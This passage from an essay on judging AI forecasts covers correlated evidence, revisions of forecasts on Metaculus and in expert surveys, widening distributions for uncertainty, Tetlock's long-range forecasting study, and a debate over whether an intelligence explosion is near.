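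The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. If any two of $n$ outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is about as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, four questions provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, which would make the evidence for the specialists roughly 5 to 1. A thousand questions with that correlation would still provide less evidence than two independent ones. Asking about a different period or kind of outcome therefore adds much more than asking about more benchmarks in the same year.

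People who expected fast progress in 2025 and 2026 also benefited from this correlation. They were right about benchmarks, time horizons and revenue, but this may amount to only one or two good judgments. The correlation makes calibration hard to assess too. If a forecaster gives four independent events a 10% chance each, those forecasts imply a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four happen. If one cause determines all four, the chance is 1 in 10, and a forecaster who sees them all happen may just have been unlucky.

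### Revisions that a forecaster could have foreseen

We can also learn something from how people change their forecasts, even before anyone knows the outcome. A good forecaster's probability should equal the average of what they expect it to be later:

$$p_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{later}}]$$

A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance but fully expects next year's models to raise this to 60% should give it 60% now. News will still change a good forecaster's probabilities, often by a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction. Many revisions in a row in the same direction suggest that the forecaster keeps underreacting to news.

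Median dates need slightly more care, because they should move later as time passes without the event. Suppose a forecaster is certain that an event will happen between 2027 and 2036, with each year equally likely, so the median is the end of 2031. If the event doesn't happen in 2027 or 2028, the median moves to the end of 2032, even though the forecaster has learned nothing else.

The surveys of AI researchers give mixed results on this test. The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in a single year. ChatGPT was released during that year, and one jump after surprising news isn't a predictable drift. Each round also surveyed different people.

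Forecasts for narrower tasks look worse. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do this, they moved the date to 2025, which was the right direction but not far enough. They revised their forecast for the Millennium Prize problems in the wrong direction, from about 2050 in the 2023 survey to 2054 in the next one, less than two years before OpenAI announced a solution.

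AI 2027 has moved its forecast dates in both directions. It pushed them back by several years in December 2025. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder was 2028, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. In November, the AI 2027 group brought its date for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027.

The revisions did not follow a predictable direction, so the authors pass the test, but the reasons for the changes are less reassuring. Both the December and November changes came largely from new estimates of how much AI speeds up research, which is poorly measured. These estimates moved the dates later and then earlier again. A forecaster who knows that a date depends on such a number should give a range wide enough to cover both dates.

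### Metaculus's AGI questions

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from the public and combines them. It has two well-known questions about AGI, both with a long history of revisions.

The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
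- score 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- score as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, from images of the exam
- learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*

The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A copy under the same title on Manifold, a prediction market, lists the conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, conducted with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it. It must also assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions, average 90% on a broad set of exam questions with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The question resolves after a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a majority vote of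 the question's author and two AI experts.

80,000 Hours objects that this definition is both too strict and too loose. The model car task requires robotics, where AI lags, so AI could do most remote jobs before it meets the definition. But the definition doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could also meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

Forecasts for the easier question, weak AGI, moved earlier quickly at first. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports a median of 2050 in early 2020 and October 2042 about two years later. By around spring 2023 it was January 2026. That date passed without a qualifying system. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of December 11, 2026 in December 2024, and by June 2026 the median was June 2028. So for at least 18 months,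 the median forecast stayed about two years away, while AI improved very fast.

The question's conditions may explain some of this. AI has become much better at mathematics and conversation, but the question requires one system to pass all four tests, and a developer gains little by arranging that. The Loebner condition is also awkward, since a separate Metaculus question about the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as ambiguous in March 2025.

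The early history of the harder question is less clear. The median was around 2032 in late 2020 and as late as 2047 in October 2021. The Decoder gives a median of mid-2057 for about spring 2022, but forecasters at the time were discussing a fall from 2042 to 2036. New participants may have caused part of the 2022 change, because the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month, and that many newcomers can move the median a lot even if nobody else revises their forecast.

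The later forecasts are clearer. The last column of this table comes from drawing straight lines between the quartiles.

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Chance by November 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 44% |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 52% |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 | 36% |
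| July to October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 50% |

The median moved both earlier and later within two years, so there is no steady drift here either. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* records a median of April 2033 in February 2026. Forecasters had moved the date three years later during a year in which AI beat most predictions.

We can also test whether the swings were too large. A well-calibrated probability that starts at $p$ ends at 0 or 1, and if its changes are unpredictable, their squares should add up to $p(1-p)$ on average. Starting from 44%, this is about 0.25. The squares of the three changes in the table (8, 16 and 14 points) add up to about 0.05, a fifth of the expected total. The swings between these dates may have been larger, but the table shows no sign of overreaction.

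Past revisions can show that forecasters reacted too slowly, but they are a poor guide to how much further forecasters should move their estimates. One extrapolation made before October 2023 found that the median date for the harder question was getting earlier by 5.5 years per year. At that rate, it would have met the current date in October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts made since 2022 was steeper and met the current date on 31 October 2023, but AGI didn't arrive on either date.

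### What more humility does to a forecast

A common response to such a record is that forecasters should be less confident. That would mean assigning more probability to very early dates for AGI as well as to later ones, though people often take it to mean only that AGI is likely to come later.

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 has a median forecast of four years until AGI and is 80% sure it will take between two and eight. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, fits this forecast well because it makes a wait under half the median as likely as one over double the median. If the forecaster has been overconfident, a simple correction is to keep the median and double the spread on the logarithmic scale, which widens the 80% range to between one and 16 years.

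| Chance of arrival within | Original forecast | Doubled spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 10% |
| 2 years | 10% | 26% |
| 4 years | 50% | 50% |
| 8 years | 90% | 74% |
| 13 years | about 98% | 86% |

The chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2040 rises from about 2% to 14%. But the chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 also rises, from 10% to 26%. A government that had treated such an early date as unlikely would need to prepare for it.

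The same correction also changes the forecasts of people who expect AGI late. In spring 2026, the standing panel of experts gave a forecast that, assuming AGI arrives this century, is close to a lognormal curve with a median of 24 years and quartiles at about 14 and 42 years. That curve gives AGI about a 1% chance of arriving within four years. Doubling the spread raises the chance to 13%, so the claim that nobody can predict AI is a poor reason to dismiss the possibility of AGI in the next few years.

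Another kind of humility does lower the early probabilities. The forecaster with the four-year median might suspect that the whole argument is wrong and that AGI won't arrive this century. Giving that possibility a 20% weight reduces the chance of AGI within two years from 10% to 8%, and the chance within 13 years from about 98% to 79%. The right correction therefore depends on whether the forecaster doubts the speed of progress or doubts that current progress leads to AGI at all.

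It is hard to know how much to widen any particular forecast. In the one-year forecasts for 2025, people's ranges were about wide enough on benchmarks but too narrow on revenue, and ranges that are wide enough for one year may be far too narrow for ten. In the second half of 2026, the quartiles of the pooled Metaculus forecast were roughly one and a half and ten years away, already a wider spread than even the doubled curve has.

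### Long-range forecasts outside AI

Other fields have had more time to check their long-range forecasts, but few people have checked them well. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evaluations of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with, so we can't tell whether a correct forecast was difficult or obvious.

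Many forecasts were also too vague to judge. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Some current forecasts have the same problem. According to Lee, the *State of AI Report 2026* ends its nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. However, the report does grade its own previous ten predictions, with two marked right, five partly right and three wrong.

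The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran one of the few proper tests. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists in international politics and well-informed non-specialists how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes in national borders. The last forecasts could be checked in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

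| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Others' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The specialists did clearly better than the others on nuclear weapons. They also beat a rule that used the actual frequency of change as the probability for every country, although nobody could have known that frequency in advance. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast. So some people can forecast 25 years ahead with skill, but knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee it.

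Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from this result. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, they spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI changes quickly, so the good result on nuclear weapons is weak support for trusting anyone's AI forecast for 2040.

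Most people underestimated how risk accumulates, a finding that could carry over more directly to AGI forecasts. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, but people's 25-year answers tended to stay too close to their five-year ones. A person who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2031 and only 20% by 2051 may be making this mistake, unless they have a reason to expect progress to slow down.

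The study also shows that a good forecasting record can depend on a rare event not happening. The nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, compared with 13% among the others, and scored better because none was used. If one had been, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. A strong record from years without sudden change is therefore a poor reason to rule out a sudden change in AI.

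### Three claims about an exponential transition

People who say that an exponential transition is near often claim that measured AI ability will keep growing exponentially, that AI will increasingly speed up its own development, and that the economy will follow. Exponential growth isn't necessarily fast, since an economy that grows by 2.5% every year is also growing exponentially.

Separating the claims matters because their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone gives the first a 90% chance, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 40% if both are true. All three together then have an 18% chance. (AI could still transform the economy more slowly without the second claim.)

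The first claim has the best support. METR's time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, and three of the four measures that Epoch AI tested had sped up. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how models went from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. But most of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. The early part of an S-curve also looks like an exponential, so we can't predict from past growth when the exponential growth will end.

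The strongest evidence for the second claim is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Patel adds one figure from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 at the end of August. This measures how much AI they used and is weak evidence of what they got from it. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work, up from less than 1% in February.

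Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast ($1/0.74$). That is less than METR's estimate implies, so AI must also be helping with work that people still lead, or one of the figures is misleading.

An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Patel expects this because AI research rewards persistently trying many combinations of known ideas, which AI already does well in mathematics. An AI company is satisfied if a new training method works, whereas a mathematician wants to understand why something is true. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier.

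The example shows that researchers miss useful combinations, but we know only in hindsight which combination worked. A company in 2015 would have had to test many that didn't. Checking a proof takes little computation, but testing whether an idea improves a large model can take a lot. If computation is scarce, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the second claim for similar reasons. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo published on November 27, Erdil describes the scenario as a feedback loop in which better AI uses a fixed supply of computation and roughly fixed data more efficiently, until the loop produces something like ten years of progress in six months. That would be a 20-fold acceleration, ten times what METR estimates at Anthropic.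 Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to make this likely and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

Kokotajlo argues that AI companies are close to automating the whole research process, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly. Erdil could accept that research will be automated soon and still doubt that this would speed up progress so much without more computation.

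Erdil and Patel disagree less than one might expect. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is very early compared with the researcher surveys. An earlier Patel interview with Erdil had a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades", so Erdil's forecast seems to have moved much earlier, although AGI and full automation aren't the same threshold. Patel's forecast changed faster. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

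Waiting until 2029 won't fully settle who was right. Suppose Kokotajlo puts the probability of an explosion by then at 55% and Erdil puts it at 20%. If there is no explosion, the evidence favors Erdil by a factor of 1.8 ($0.80/0.45$). If there is one, it favors Kokotajlo by a factor of 2.75. Someone who trusts them equally today should be 64% confident in Erdil's judgment in the first case and 73% confident in Kokotajlo's in the second.

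Other experts are also divided. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The same month, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argued that one is not imminent. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, questions whether AI safety discussions should center on such an event (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

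The third claim has the least support so far. Output per hour is growing at an ordinary rate and unemployment is low, but both would also be true shortly before a fast change. Forecasts that assume AGI has arrived are better evidence of what people expect. On Metaculus, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, with quartiles of 3.4% and 11.6%. At 7.4%, the world economy would double in less than ten years. The median forecast for the share of Americans with jobs is 39.7%, compared with about 60% of adults now.

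Those forecasts describe a much faster transition than economists expect. Even under rapid AI progress, the median economist forecasts growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. But only 35 people had answered the question about growth and 28 the one about jobs, and people who answer such questions are probably unusually interested in AI. The lower quartile for growth, 3.4%, is also close to what the economists forecast for the US, so even in this group a substantial minority expects no explosive growth within five years of AGI's arrival.
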